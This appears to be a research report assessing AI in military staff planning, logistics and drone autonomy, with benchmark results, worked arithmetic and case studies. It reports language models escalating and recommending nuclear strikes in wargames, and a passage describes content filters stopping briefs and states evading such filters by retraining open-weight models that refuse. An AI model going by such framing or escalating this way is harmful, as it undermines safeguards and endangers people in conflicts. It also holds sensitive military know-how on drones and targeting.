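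The exact wording of such a limit can change the plan. In an example from Bagci and colleagues, a commander faces situations A and B equally often. A cautious plan is worth 0.8 in both, and it never causes a violation in A but causes one 10% of the time in B. Standing down is always safe and is worth 0.3. If the commander accepts an average violation rate of 5%, the software should choose the cautious plan in both situations, since 0% and 10% average 5%. If the 5% limit applies to each situation separately, the software has to choose standing down in B, and the average value falls to 0.55. The average limit therefore allows a higher value, but all of the violations happen in B.

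Showing that a plan is safe also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time, a tester needs at least 59 trials without a violation, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. No air force could fly 59 real strikes to check one plan, but a university can simulate them. This kind of research is within reach of a state such as Turkey. However, the rates apply only to the simulated air defences, and a military would need good intelligence to model the real ones.

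### MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models in much more detail. It evaluated 20 models on mission analysis, the first step of staff planning. Most of the team work for the AI company Scale AI.

Experts in military planning wrote ten imaginary crises set in real places. For each one, the model receives 10 to 12 documents, such as intelligence summaries, orders, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The longest set is about 243,000 characters long. The documents are deliberately incomplete, and they contain some unconfirmed reports and some figures that contradict each other. The model has to write a brief of no more than 3,000 words covering matters such as the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and likely decisions.

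The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises. Some cover facts stated explicitly in one document, some require the model to combine several facts, and some require it to infer a judgement. In one crisis, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while staff prepare for a possible change of regime, which the president has not approved. A good brief has to point out the tension between the two and treat them separately.

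Most requirements are things the brief should contain, with a weight of 9 if they are critically important, 5 if important and 2 if slightly important. The rest are specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, with a weight of 5 or 9. The score is

$$S = \frac{G - M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total weight of everything the brief should contain, $G$ is the weight of the part it does contain, and $M$ is the weight of the listed mistakes it makes. A perfect brief scores 1.

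A fuller brief can score much worse than a less complete one if it makes a heavily weighted mistake. Suppose there are three things to include, with weights of 9, 5 and 2, and one possible mistake with a weight of 9. A brief that includes the first two and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that includes all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.

A language model, GPT-5.6, did the grading. To check its grades, four qualified military planners graded 190 of the same items. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The planners' kappa was 0.42, so they often disagreed. Adding GPT-5.6 as a fifth grader lowered it only slightly, to 0.41. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the 16 main models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.6 did.

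The grading is therefore about as consistent as human grading of plans, which is not very consistent. Agreement was weakest on the most serious mistakes, where the kappa between GPT-5.6 and the majority of the planners was 0.21. So the count of about four mistakes per brief, roughly two of them critical, is less reliable than the figures for what the briefs included.

| Model | Weights | Score (95% interval) | Requirements met |
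|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 0.574 (0.504–0.646) | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.540 (0.458–0.625) | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.514 (0.427–0.600) | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.505 (0.431–0.579) | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.485 (0.411–0.556) | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.481 (0.414–0.550) | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 0.428 (0.282–0.558) | 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.302 (0.229–0.380) | 38% |

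The table shows eight of the 20 models, including the best and the worst. The last column counts each mistake avoided as a requirement met. The best model's briefs contained 59% of the things they should have included.

The models did worse the more they had to infer. On average they met 58% of the requirements for facts stated in one document, 49% of those that involved combining facts, and 33% of those that called for inference. They were good at listing the limits on an operation (72%) and poor at working out what the commander would need to know before each decision (31%).

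Most failures were omissions. A keyword search of the grader's explanations classed 60% of the failed items as missing altogether and fewer than 2% as wrong or unsupported, with 28% unclassified. In the Cuban crisis, one document names seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners", so staff could not tell from it which embassies to call. Another of the model's briefs on the same crisis named all seven. The first brief also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses without explaining how protecting civilians would exploit them.

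Staff who need the tool because they lack experience are the least likely to notice what it leaves out. An officer can check a doubtful statement against the documents, but will notice an omission only if they already know what should be there.

The study has no human baseline, because a planning team takes a week or more to write such a brief and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues spent their experts' time on the requirements instead. A real staff might meet 90% of the requirements or 50%, so the test cannot show whether the best model is better or worse than people. The planners who checked the grading did not see the source documents, so the study also does not directly show that a higher score means a more useful brief.

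The test also covers only one planning step in one military tradition. The models have learned a good deal about American doctrine from published documents, so any country that uses them can learn the basics of that doctrine. They might do worse with the doctrine of a military that publishes little or writes in a less common language.

### Open and closed models compared

The most important result for proliferation is that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models. It scored 0.505 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.08. GLM-5.3 also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, though again within the margin of error. Even if open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones, a state that could not buy access to Claude would apparently lose little on this task.

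The word limit may hide part of the closed models' lead. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran every model without it, Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first, with a score of 0.699. Scores rose by 0.098 on average. If GLM-5.3 gained that much, it would score about 0.60, well behind Claude. A staff using a model would not notice the difference in a short brief but might in a long reference document.

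A smaller power also does not need to match the richest users' spending on each answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had five models reason at greater length before answering. The three models with full figures reasoned about 14 to 147 times as much, but the five models' scores changed by no more than 0.08, in no consistent direction. The choice of model mattered more, and Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful computer, came last with 0.302. A military that wants the quality of GLM-5.3 without sending its secrets to a foreign company needs a server that can run a much larger model than Gemma.

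Another disadvantage of closed models for a military customer is that a content filter can cut off their output. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 stopped nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence without explanation. These were all five of its briefs on one crisis and four of five on another. Excluding these briefs would raise the model's score from 0.428 to 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of nine models on military decisions, also reports refusals as a result in their own right.

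Companies enforce their policies on military use partly through filters of this kind. The filters hamper an authorised staff officer as much as anyone else, and may do so without warning during a crisis. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is not subject to a supplier's filter, and it can retrain the model if the model itself refuses. For a smaller power that doubts whether an American company would support it in a war, this independence may matter more than a difference of a few hundredths of a point on a benchmark.

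### Comparisons with human players

Unlike MA-Bench, which mostly tests staff work, wargames mostly test judgement in a crisis. Researchers like wargames partly because people have already played them, which gives a human comparison that MA-Bench lacks.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and menus of actions that groups of MBA students had used in four crisis simulations. Three were about international crises, including one over Taiwan, and the fourth was about an American wildfire. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

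In the first round the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round this fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as chance. Each menu had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17–33% of the time. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, even though their explanations mostly stressed cooperation and stability. The students escalated too, but more moderately.

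The students were not military experts, and the simulations had no right answers, so a model's answers could differ from theirs without being wrong. The falling agreement matters more for people who hope to use models in place of human players. A model can respond much as a person would early in a game and less so as the game goes on, so a staff that rehearses against one may be preparing for an opponent who does not behave like a person.

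The main comparison with experts dates from 2024, when Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national-security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily influenced by how the scenario was framed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews later work that raises similar concerns. In one simulation where newer models played rival leaders, the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them.

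Inconsistency is a more immediate problem for a staff that wants advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A smaller power whose officers work in another language therefore can't assume that English-language test results apply to it. In a separate evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records, models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia, a bias that might distort their advice to some governments.

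Human players were clearly better than AI models at reading a battlefield in 2025. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), people from military academies and strategy-gaming groups scored 79.9 for situational awareness, compared with 58.2 for the best model. The models in that test are now obsolete, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. None of these studies compares current models with experienced staff officers on a full planning task.

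### Small staffs and large ones

None of these experiments shows whether AI helps a small staff more than a large one, since none compares the two.

Suppose, using the captain's estimate from May 2026, that a planning team can complete one task an hour without the tool and five with it. A large headquarters has ten teams and a small one has two. If each headquarters has 100 tasks an hour to do, the tool raises output from ten to 50 at the large one and from two to ten at the small one, so the large one still does five times as much. If each has only 20 tasks an hour, the large headquarters finishes all 20 while the small one completes ten, and the lead shrinks to two to one. On these assumptions, a tool that speeds everyone up equally helps the small staff catch up only when the large staff has capacity to spare.

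There is some reason to think large staffs do reach such a limit. A commander can choose only one plan, and the fiftieth option is unlikely to be much better than the tenth. A staff of five also has to do much of the same reading as a staff of 50. The longest set of documents in MA-Bench is about 40,000 words, and software that reads it in minutes saves the smaller staff a larger share of its time.

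A large staff is better placed to check the software's plans. It can have a lawyer, a weather officer and a logistician each look for what the software has missed in their own field, while in a small staff one officer may have to cover all three. Specialists would be more likely to catch errors like those in DASH-2 and omissions like those in MA-Bench, so a large staff might get better plans from the same tool. It can also spare people to prepare the data.

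Some states with shrinking forces still want these tools. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) was written by a team that includes researchers from South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. The team argues for automated planning partly because the military has fewer people to cover larger areas. It proposes a design but does not test it, and notes that secrecy makes it hard to judge how well other countries' systems work.

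A direct test would give the same crises to small and large staffs, with and without the tool, and have experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. The tool would have narrowed the gap if the small staffs' plans improved more than the large staffs' plans. With ten crises, as in MA-Bench, the test would require 40 plans, and each of the 20 written without the tool would take a planning team a week or more.

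## Models, trials and service records of AI in military logistics

Supply is easier to test than battle planning, because people can count tonnes, truck-hours and broken engines. Even so, the clearest evidence comes from calculations and simulations. The US military has used logistics software for decades but has measured little of what it achieved.

### Two depots and two brigades

Suppose depots A and B each hold 50 tonnes of ammunition, and brigades 1 and 2 each need 50 tonnes. The table gives the truck-hours needed to deliver one tonne.

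| | To brigade 1 | To brigade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From depot A | 2 | 3 |
| From depot B | 4 | 9 |

A clerk who always uses the fastest route first sends all of A's stock to brigade 1, which takes 50 × 2 = 100 truck-hours. B must then supply brigade 2 over the slowest road, which takes 50 × 9 = 450, for a total of 550 truck-hours. In the best plan, A supplies brigade 2 (50 × 3 = 150) and B supplies brigade 1 (50 × 4 = 200), for a total of 350.

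To see why nothing beats 350, let $x$ be the number of tonnes that A sends to brigade 1. A has $50-x$ left for brigade 2, so B has to send $x$ to brigade 2 and $50-x$ to brigade 1. The total in truck-hours is

$$2x + 3(50-x) + 4(50-x) + 9x = 350 + 4x$$

Every tonne sent by the cheapest route therefore adds four truck-hours to the total. An officer can work this out on paper for four routes, and optimisation software can do it for thousands.

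If the army has 400 truck-hours, the best plan delivers all 100 tonnes with 50 truck-hours to spare, while the clerk's method delivers 83 tonnes and leaves brigade 2 a third short. If it has only 300, it can deliver at most 90 tonnes, with brigade 2 getting 40. Giving brigade 2 its full 50 would lower the total to 87.5 tonnes, but a commander might still prefer that if brigade 2 is about to attack. Software can calculate these options, but it cannot supply the missing trucks or decide which brigade matters more.

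The software also depends on accurate numbers in the table. If shelling has slowed the road from A to brigade 2 from three truck-hours per tonne to six, and nobody has reported it, the 350-hour plan will take 500 hours.

### Planning for an enemy who attacks supplies

The best plan puts 50 tonnes on each of two roads, so an enemy who destroys everything on one road destroys half the ammunition. If each depot instead splits its stock equally between the brigades, each of the four roads carries 25 tonnes, which halves the worst loss. Setting $x$ to 25 in the formula shows that this takes 450 truck-hours, 100 more than the best plan. An army with only 400 truck-hours can reduce the worst loss only to 37.5 tonnes. This protection is valuable now that drones attack supply trucks, but it requires spare trucks.

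Norris and colleagues study the same trade-off for bases instead of roads. In some of their simulations the enemy may see where aircraft, fuel and munitions have gone and change its attack to suit. They calculate the new probability of each attack as

$$p' = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda e$$

where $p$ is the original probability, $\lambda$ is the chance that the enemy sees the deployment, and $e$ is the share of the total danger to the deployed forces that comes from that attack. In one test, the planner starts with a 95% chance of no attack and a 5% chance of a heavy attack on Kadena, an American air base in Japan and the most valuable base in the simulation. A planner who trusts those odds puts everything at Kadena, which makes $e$ equal to 1. If the enemy has a 50% chance of noticing, the probability of the attack rises from 5% to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 52.5%.

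The proposed remedy is to place the forces, recalculate the enemy's probabilities, and repeat until the placement stops changing. When the enemy was certain to see the deployment, this scored 158% higher for efficiency in the Kadena test than planning once. But in two of the other three tests it scored less than half as much as planning once, because the repeated calculation moved forces back towards the threatened bases. In a separate comparison, it was beaten in both a Pacific and a European setting by a much simpler rule, which values each base by its worst scenario and fills the best base first. In the Pacific, the simpler rule scored 0.338 for readiness under attack, compared with 0.320 for the more elaborate method and 0.272 for ignoring the threat.

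Some other results also look better than they are. The gain of up to 19.8% from marking down endangered bases came from a test with only five threat scenarios. With 100 scenarios the gain was 9.9%, which is probably a better guide because a few scenarios can exaggerate the differences between bases. Random placement scored 25% higher than filling the most valuable bases first, but only because the efficiency score rewards having something at every base.

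Every method took less than a millisecond, even with 200 assets and 30 bases, so a smaller power could run any of them on a laptop.

### Supply algorithms written by language models

Designing good algorithms for operations research (OR), the branch of mathematics that deals with planning and logistics problems, has usually required specialists. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested whether language models could do it. The test problems came from published research on managing stock, deciding which job a server should do next, and choosing which products to offer for sale. The first two have clear military equivalents, such as ordering shells that take weeks to arrive and deciding which vehicle a workshop should repair next.

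In the harder version of the test, a model received only a description of a type of problem and the rough range of the numbers. It had to write one program to handle every case of that type. It got a single prompt, with no hints about the method, and at most an hour of computing time. Baek compared the results with those of the best method the original researchers had reported for each case.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on average beat the best reported method or came within 0.1% of it in all ten types of problem. In one set of inventory problems too large to solve exactly, its costs were 2.5–4.1% lower. It wrote the program for these problems in about ten minutes. An earlier approach trained a separate neural network for each case, and tuning took roughly 6,000 processor-hours.

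The program is readable, and its central rule is fairly simple:

$$\text{order} = T - m + k s$$

Here $T$ is the target level of stock, $m$ is the stock expected to remain just before the order arrives, $s$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $k$ sets the size of the safety margin. Suppose a depot has a target of 1,000 shells and an expected 600 left, with a standard deviation of 100. If $k$ is 0.5, it orders 1,000 − 600 + 50 = 450. The program finds good values for $T$ and $k$ by simulation. The rule adds a safety margin to an already published policy, so the model adapted a known idea.

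This ability is very recent. On six stock problems small enough to solve exactly, the program written by GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, produced costs 30–79% above the optimum. The program written by GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, kept costs within 0.14% of the optimum on all six.

A state with few specialists could benefit a great deal, because the person who describes the problem must still do so precisely but no longer needs to know the research literature on solving it. Baek did not allow the finished programs to call a language model, so they would keep working if the AI company later cut off the customer. A smaller power might therefore need access to a strong model only once. Baek tested only closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results do not show how well open-weight models would do.

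The test leaves out much of what makes military supply difficult. Every problem came with a complete mathematical description and exact figures for costs, delivery times and average demand. In the example of the two brigades, this would mean looking for the 350-hour plan with all four roads already measured. Wartime demand can also jump in ways that a stable average doesn't capture. When Baek asked for one program to cover every kind of queueing network, it performed much worse than programs written for each kind. The models may also have seen the published problems during training, which Baek only partly rules out.

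Still, the results show that a language model can now write inventory software, which weakens the doubt in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* about whether such models add much to it.

### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

The best-known success of AI in military logistics long predates language models. In November 1989 an exercise exposed bottlenecks in the American system for moving and supplying forces. A year later, as the United States prepared for the Gulf War, developers proposed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) and built a prototype in eight weeks. It reached the military's transport command at the start of Operation Desert Storm in 1991. Planners used it to work out how to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. It let them check quickly whether a transport plan was feasible and revise it when circumstances changed.

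Histories of AI often repeat the claim that by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI over the previous 30 years. They usually give no calculation. The deployment happened only once, so any figure for savings depends on an estimate of what it would have cost with the old methods. The total could also include anything from cancelled flights to staff time. DART clearly impressed its users, but the savings claim is better treated as an anecdote.

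DART is stronger evidence that a small team can build useful logistics software quickly when a war is coming. It also helped with moving an army between continents, which few countries do.

### Predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance has a longer documented record. The US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapons and issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the armed services had made limited progress for most of the next 20 years. They were running pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts of failure.

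The services nevertheless reported some impressive results:

| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in avoided costs over six years |
| Chinook helicopters | $24 million in avoided costs |
| Amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime, 69% fewer maintenance hours and 6% higher availability after 18 months |
| Navy jets | About 80% fewer incidents in which pilots suffered from problems such as lack of oxygen |
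| Eight C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 fewer hours of unscheduled maintenance, worth $1.2 million, in under two years |

These figures come from the organisations running the programmes, and GAO reports that the services generally lacked the measures to evaluate the programmes. Army aviation officials said they did not have enough historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. Predictive maintenance also does not always use AI, so machine learning might account for little of even a proven saving.

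There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The army said the Black Hawk programme freed 5,324 maintenance hours, which works out at about $40,000 in avoided costs per hour, compared with under $4,000 for the Chinook. Most of the Black Hawk saving must therefore come from something other than labour, and its size depends on what the army counts as an avoided cost. The navy's incidents had risen from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017, two years before its programme began, so some of the later fall might have happened anyway. The amphibious vehicles' availability, the most important figure for a commander, rose by only 6% even though maintenance hours fell by more than two-thirds.

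GAO made 16 recommendations and reports that the services had carried out nine of them by January 2026. Six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. The navy has set up metrics and reporting for its own ships and aircraft, but the army, air force and Marine Corps have not finished either task. The army expects that it may develop its metrics in 2027, 25 years after the first policy on predictive maintenance. GAO (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that American military readiness got worse over much the same period. That is weak evidence against predictive maintenance, since the services used so little of it.

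Predictive maintenance depends on staff time and supply rules as well as good forecasts. Mechanics at one base told the auditors that documenting predictive work took time away from urgent repairs. The services have also had to start changing their rules so that units can order a part before the old one breaks. Otherwise, a unit might know that a gearbox was about to fail but be unable to get a replacement.

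Some researchers try to solve these problems together. In *Smart Commander*, Si, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained programs to manage a simulated fleet of military aircraft. One program chooses the missions, and three others assign aircraft, schedule repairs and order spare parts. The team, which includes an engineer from China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer, reports that this arrangement clearly outperformed both fixed rules and a single program doing everything. A simulator can generate as many breakdowns as the programs need for training, which might help a country with a small fleet. But the simulator needs failure rates for each part, and a small fleet provides little data on them.

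### Logistics in smaller powers

Ukraine is probably the most important case among smaller powers. Its units can order drones and other equipment through online systems, and ground robots carry supplies to positions too dangerous for lorries. Neither necessarily uses AI, because an online order form is ordinary software and people steer most of the robots remotely.

Online ordering and robots could still make it easier for Ukraine to introduce AI. Online orders record which unit asked for what and when, which is the information forecasting software needs. These records would spare Ukraine the American problem of a central agency that sees one large quarterly order instead of steady weekly ones. A robot that could drive itself when jamming cuts its radio link would be a clearer use of AI. To show that AI had improved supply, Ukraine would need to compare the share of requested supplies that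 arrived, and how quickly, before and after introducing it. The number of orders placed or robots delivered would not show this.

Finland illustrates the choices facing a small state that wants to buy AI rather than build it. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper from Tampere University, concludes that a military could readily build some applications from Microsoft's commercial cloud services, particularly for summarising and drafting text. It also raises severe concerns about security and whether the services would remain accessible. The optimisation programs described above are small enough to run on a military's own computers, so they would not depend on the cloud.

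### Whether better allocation favours the poorer side

Better allocation may help the poorer side most, because it has no slack and every wasted truck-hour means ammunition that does not arrive. The example of the two depots shows that this is true only within limits. The larger side may instead gain most, because it has more data and more to coordinate.

| Truck-hours available | Tonnes delivered, cheapest route first | Tonnes delivered, best plan |
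|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 61 | 70 |
| 300 | 72 | 90 |
| 350 | 78 | 100 |
| 400 | 83 | 100 |
| 550 | 100 | 100 |

Allocation software helps most when an army is short of transport, but not desperately so. An army with 550 truck-hours delivers everything even with a bad plan, so software does not increase its deliveries. With 350 truck-hours, software adds 22 tonnes, and the army delivers as much as the one with 550. With only 100, software adds nothing, because the army's best plan is to use the road that takes the fewest truck-hours until it runs out of them.

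The richer army saves 200 truck-hours with the best plan and can use 100 of them to spread its ammunition over all four roads. This cuts what the enemy can destroy in one attack from 50 tonnes to 25. The army with 350 truck-hours needs all of them to deliver its ammunition, so it has none left to reduce this risk. If both sides adopt the software, the poorer army catches up in deliveries, while the richer army's supplies become harder to disrupt. Which effect matters more depends on how well each side can attack the other's supplies.

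Planning is also harder for larger forces, which favours the second view. If each depot supplies exactly one brigade, two depots and two brigades allow only two possible plans, while 20 of each allow about 2.4 billion billion. Experienced officers can often find a good plan for a small force without help, so a large force probably has more waste for software to remove, and DART fits this pattern.

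The larger side's advantage is clearest where software has to learn from past records. The US Navy chose its Arleigh Burke destroyers for predictive maintenance partly because they had more reliable historical data than its other ships. A navy with three frigates might have to buy forecasts from a manufacturer that collects data from many customers. A smaller power therefore probably has more to gain from software that allocates trucks and stock than from software that predicts breakdowns. No published trial has compared the gains of a rich army and a poor one, so this judgement is based on arithmetic and on what each kind of software needs to work.

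## Technical tests of drone autonomy

Drones are easier to test than supply systems, because anyone watching can see whether a drone reached its target. The meaning of a success depends on which part of the job the software did. A drone called autonomous may be able to choose what to attack, or only to hold its course after losing contact with its pilot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also distinguishes the autonomy of a single drone from software that coordinates many of them.

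### What drones can do without a pilot

Almost every drone can keep itself steady, using software that reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. Cheap commercial drones have had this ability for years, so it no longer gives anyone much of an advantage.

Flying without satellite navigation is harder, but both sides in Ukraine have drones that do it with motion sensors and cameras. Steckler reports that camera navigation works poorly in low visibility and where the surroundings change quickly, as they do under shelling. The best systems combine several kinds of sensor, but each sensor adds weight and needs power and computing, so a large drone can carry them more easily than a small FPV drone.

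Terminal guidance, for the last stretch of an attack, is also in service, and it appeals to poor armies because it can lower the cost of each drone that reaches its target. If a $500 drone gets there 15% of the time, each arrival costs about $3,300. If a $300 module raises the rate to 75%, the cost falls to about $1,070 (800 ÷ 0.75). Both rates are the midpoints of the ranges that CSIS gives for Ukrainian drones without and with AI navigation. Not every drone that reaches its target destroys it, however, and Steckler notes that the strikes' precision remains low. Many pilots now avoid jamming without AI by controlling their drones through a fibre-optic cable, although the cable can tangle and shortages have made it expensive.

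Far less evidence supports letting software choose the target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a successful test of a Swedish drone, but the test relied on a map that people had drawn. Russia has gone further in combat. CSIS judges that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, because captured ones had no equipment for an operator to control them. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), operators sent the drone in the July 2026 Zaporizhzhia attack towards a petrol station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a block of flats and hit a wall. Steckler's statement that all unmanned systems still need at least one pilot therefore looks out of date, although the Russian drone was not reliable.

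According to Steckler, image recognition works reasonably well for fixed categories such as "tank". It does much worse when the answer depends on context, such as whether the tank is already a wreck or which side a soldier is on. Even quite accurate software can pick more wrong targets than right ones in a crowded place. If it recognises 90% of military lorries and mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for military ones, then on a road with ten of each it would pick, on average, nine military lorries and half a civilian one. With 200 civilian lorries instead of ten, it would pick nine military lorries and ten civilian ones. GovAI expects militaries to field imperfect systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces.

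CSIS reports that V2U drones have used visual markings to coordinate, which requires no radio. Drones that coordinate by radio can share much more information, but an enemy can jam their signals.

Drone fleets can fail even when nobody is interfering with them. In the summer of 2026 the American defence company Anduril entered a fleet of autonomous aircraft in a competition to detect and fight wildfires in Alaska. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, reports that the fleet missed its first two test fires. The cause may have had nothing to do with coordination, but *Computing on the Fly* (2026), the report of a workshop on civilian drones, looks ahead to 2035 and treats reliable fleets and real-time coordination as unsolved engineering problems.

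### Drone racing

Autonomous drones have performed best under controlled conditions, especially in racing. In 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won a championship in Abu Dhabi. The European Space Agency, where some of the work began, called it the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition (ESA, 2025). The losers included three former world champions, according to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026).

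The journal *Science Robotics* published an account of the MonoRace system in October 2026. *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026) explains how it works. A single forward-facing camera detects the gates that mark the course. The software combines the camera data with motion-sensor readings and a model of the drone to estimate its position. A small neural network then sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 100 km/h. The team had to adapt to a drone and a track that the organisers supplied.

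In the most recent match between a human pilot and an autonomous drone, in January 2026, South Korea's Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four. DroneDJ reports that the score was tied when the autonomous drone clipped a gate in the last race and failed to recover. Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, gives the institute team's best lap as 12.03 seconds, 0.8 seconds faster than the Delft team's. A 5–4 result doesn't show whether people or machines are better racers, but the ability to recover from a mishap matters a great deal in war.

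A racecourse lacks many of the difficulties of a battlefield. Its gates are easy to see and don't move, and Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes Kim as knowing the course by heart. A racing drone never has to decide whether it should hit something. Nobody uses jamming, smoke or decoys against it, as enemies do in war. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, and Steckler recalls that American marines once got past a camera equipped with AI by moving under cardboard boxes or posing as trees.

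Racing shows that very fast flight needs little computing power, and that teams outside the United States and China have the skill to achieve it. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that a Czech team finished in the top ten out of thousands of teams in an American contest for drones without human pilots. Every team had the same drone, with one camera and no satellite navigation.

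### What fits on a small drone

A network that only has to steer a drone through gates can be tiny, but following an instruction such as "find the ammunition lorries but leave the ambulances alone" requires something closer to a general-purpose language model, which is much larger.

GovAI's November 2026 study examines whether such models could work on drones when an enemy has cut off or degraded the link to the internet and data centres. A model would have to be small enough to run locally and fast enough for combat. GovAI finds that neither small, narrow models nor large general-purpose ones match a human operator. The small models react quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions that arise in battle. The large ones can reason about context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not yet proved reliable in varied conditions.

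A more capable model also needs a heavier, more expensive chip that uses more power. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) lists typical power figures for drones of different sizes and estimates that about 5–15% of that power is available for onboard electronics.

| Typical drone | Total power | Available for electronics |
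|---|---|---|
| 50 cm across, 1 kg or more | 100 W or more | 5–15 W or more |
| 25 cm across, 0.5 kg | 50 W | 2.5–7.5 W |
| 10 cm across, 10 g | 5 W | 0.25–0.75 W |

A designer can exceed these shares by accepting a shorter flight time. Adding a 25-watt computer to a drone that draws 100 watts cuts flight time by a fifth (100 ÷ 125 = 0.8), and the computer's weight cuts it further.

Memory limits both the size of the model and its speed. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a typical language model has to read all of its weights from memory. Its top speed is therefore roughly

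$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{B}{S}$$

where $B$ is the number of gigabytes the chip can read per second and $S$ is the size of the model in gigabytes. A chip that reads 100 gigabytes a second can run a 5-gigabyte model at up to 20 tokens a second, but a 50-gigabyte model at only two, if the larger model fits at all. Data centres get round this with much larger memories and by splitting the work between chips. CSET notes that chips for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations.

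Actual speeds are lower than this ceiling. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* (2026) gives nine tokens a second for a model with nine billion weights on one of its small Jetson computers. At that rate, a 45-token answer takes five seconds.

Researchers have found similar delays in tests of models on drone tasks. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest text-generating model on a small onboard computer took about four seconds per decision, and another took about 17. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model with 11 billion weights succeeded every time it ran in the cloud. On a small processor of the kind drones carry, it ran short of memory and its average delay rose to 31.4 seconds.

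At 100 km/h, the racing drone's speed, a drone covers about 110 metres in four seconds, 470 in 17 and 870 in 31.4. MonoRace's drone covers less than six centimetres between commands. A language model therefore can't steer, but it could make occasional decisions while faster software flies the drone. How well that works depends on what the drone does while it waits. UAVBench gives the example of a drone that follows its old plan for 17 seconds in strong wind on a limited battery. The paper did not measure energy use, and it says a proper test should also have the computer run navigation and image recognition at the same time.

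### The estimate of one to three years

GovAI's estimate that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years means late 2027 to late 2029 at the earliest. It is mainly an estimate about memory. The best models need far more than a drone can carry, but developers keep getting the same performance out of smaller ones. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halves every $h$ months, the wait in months is

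$$t = h \log_2\left(\frac{M}{m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the memory that today's best model needs and $m$ is the memory a drone can carry. To take round numbers that are not GovAI's, suppose the model needs 512 gigabytes and the drone can carry 16. The ratio is 32, so the requirement has to halve five times. That takes 15 months if each halving takes three months, two and a half years if it takes six, and five years if it takes a year.

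The estimate assumes that current hardware constraints and efficiency trends continue. A much better chip would bring the date forward, and slower progress in shrinking models would push it back. It also matters who makes the small models. GovAI notes that the leading American AI companies do not prioritise models that run outside data centres, and may not want their models in a combat zone where an enemy could steal the weights.

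GovAI says the date marks only when drones could physically carry such a model. To be used effectively, the model would also have to perform better on drone tasks and respond faster. A model that just fits into 16 gigabytes would produce at most about six tokens a second on the chip that reads 100 gigabytes a second. The best models in data centres will also have improved by then, so a drone with a good link will still have access to a better model than the one it can carry.

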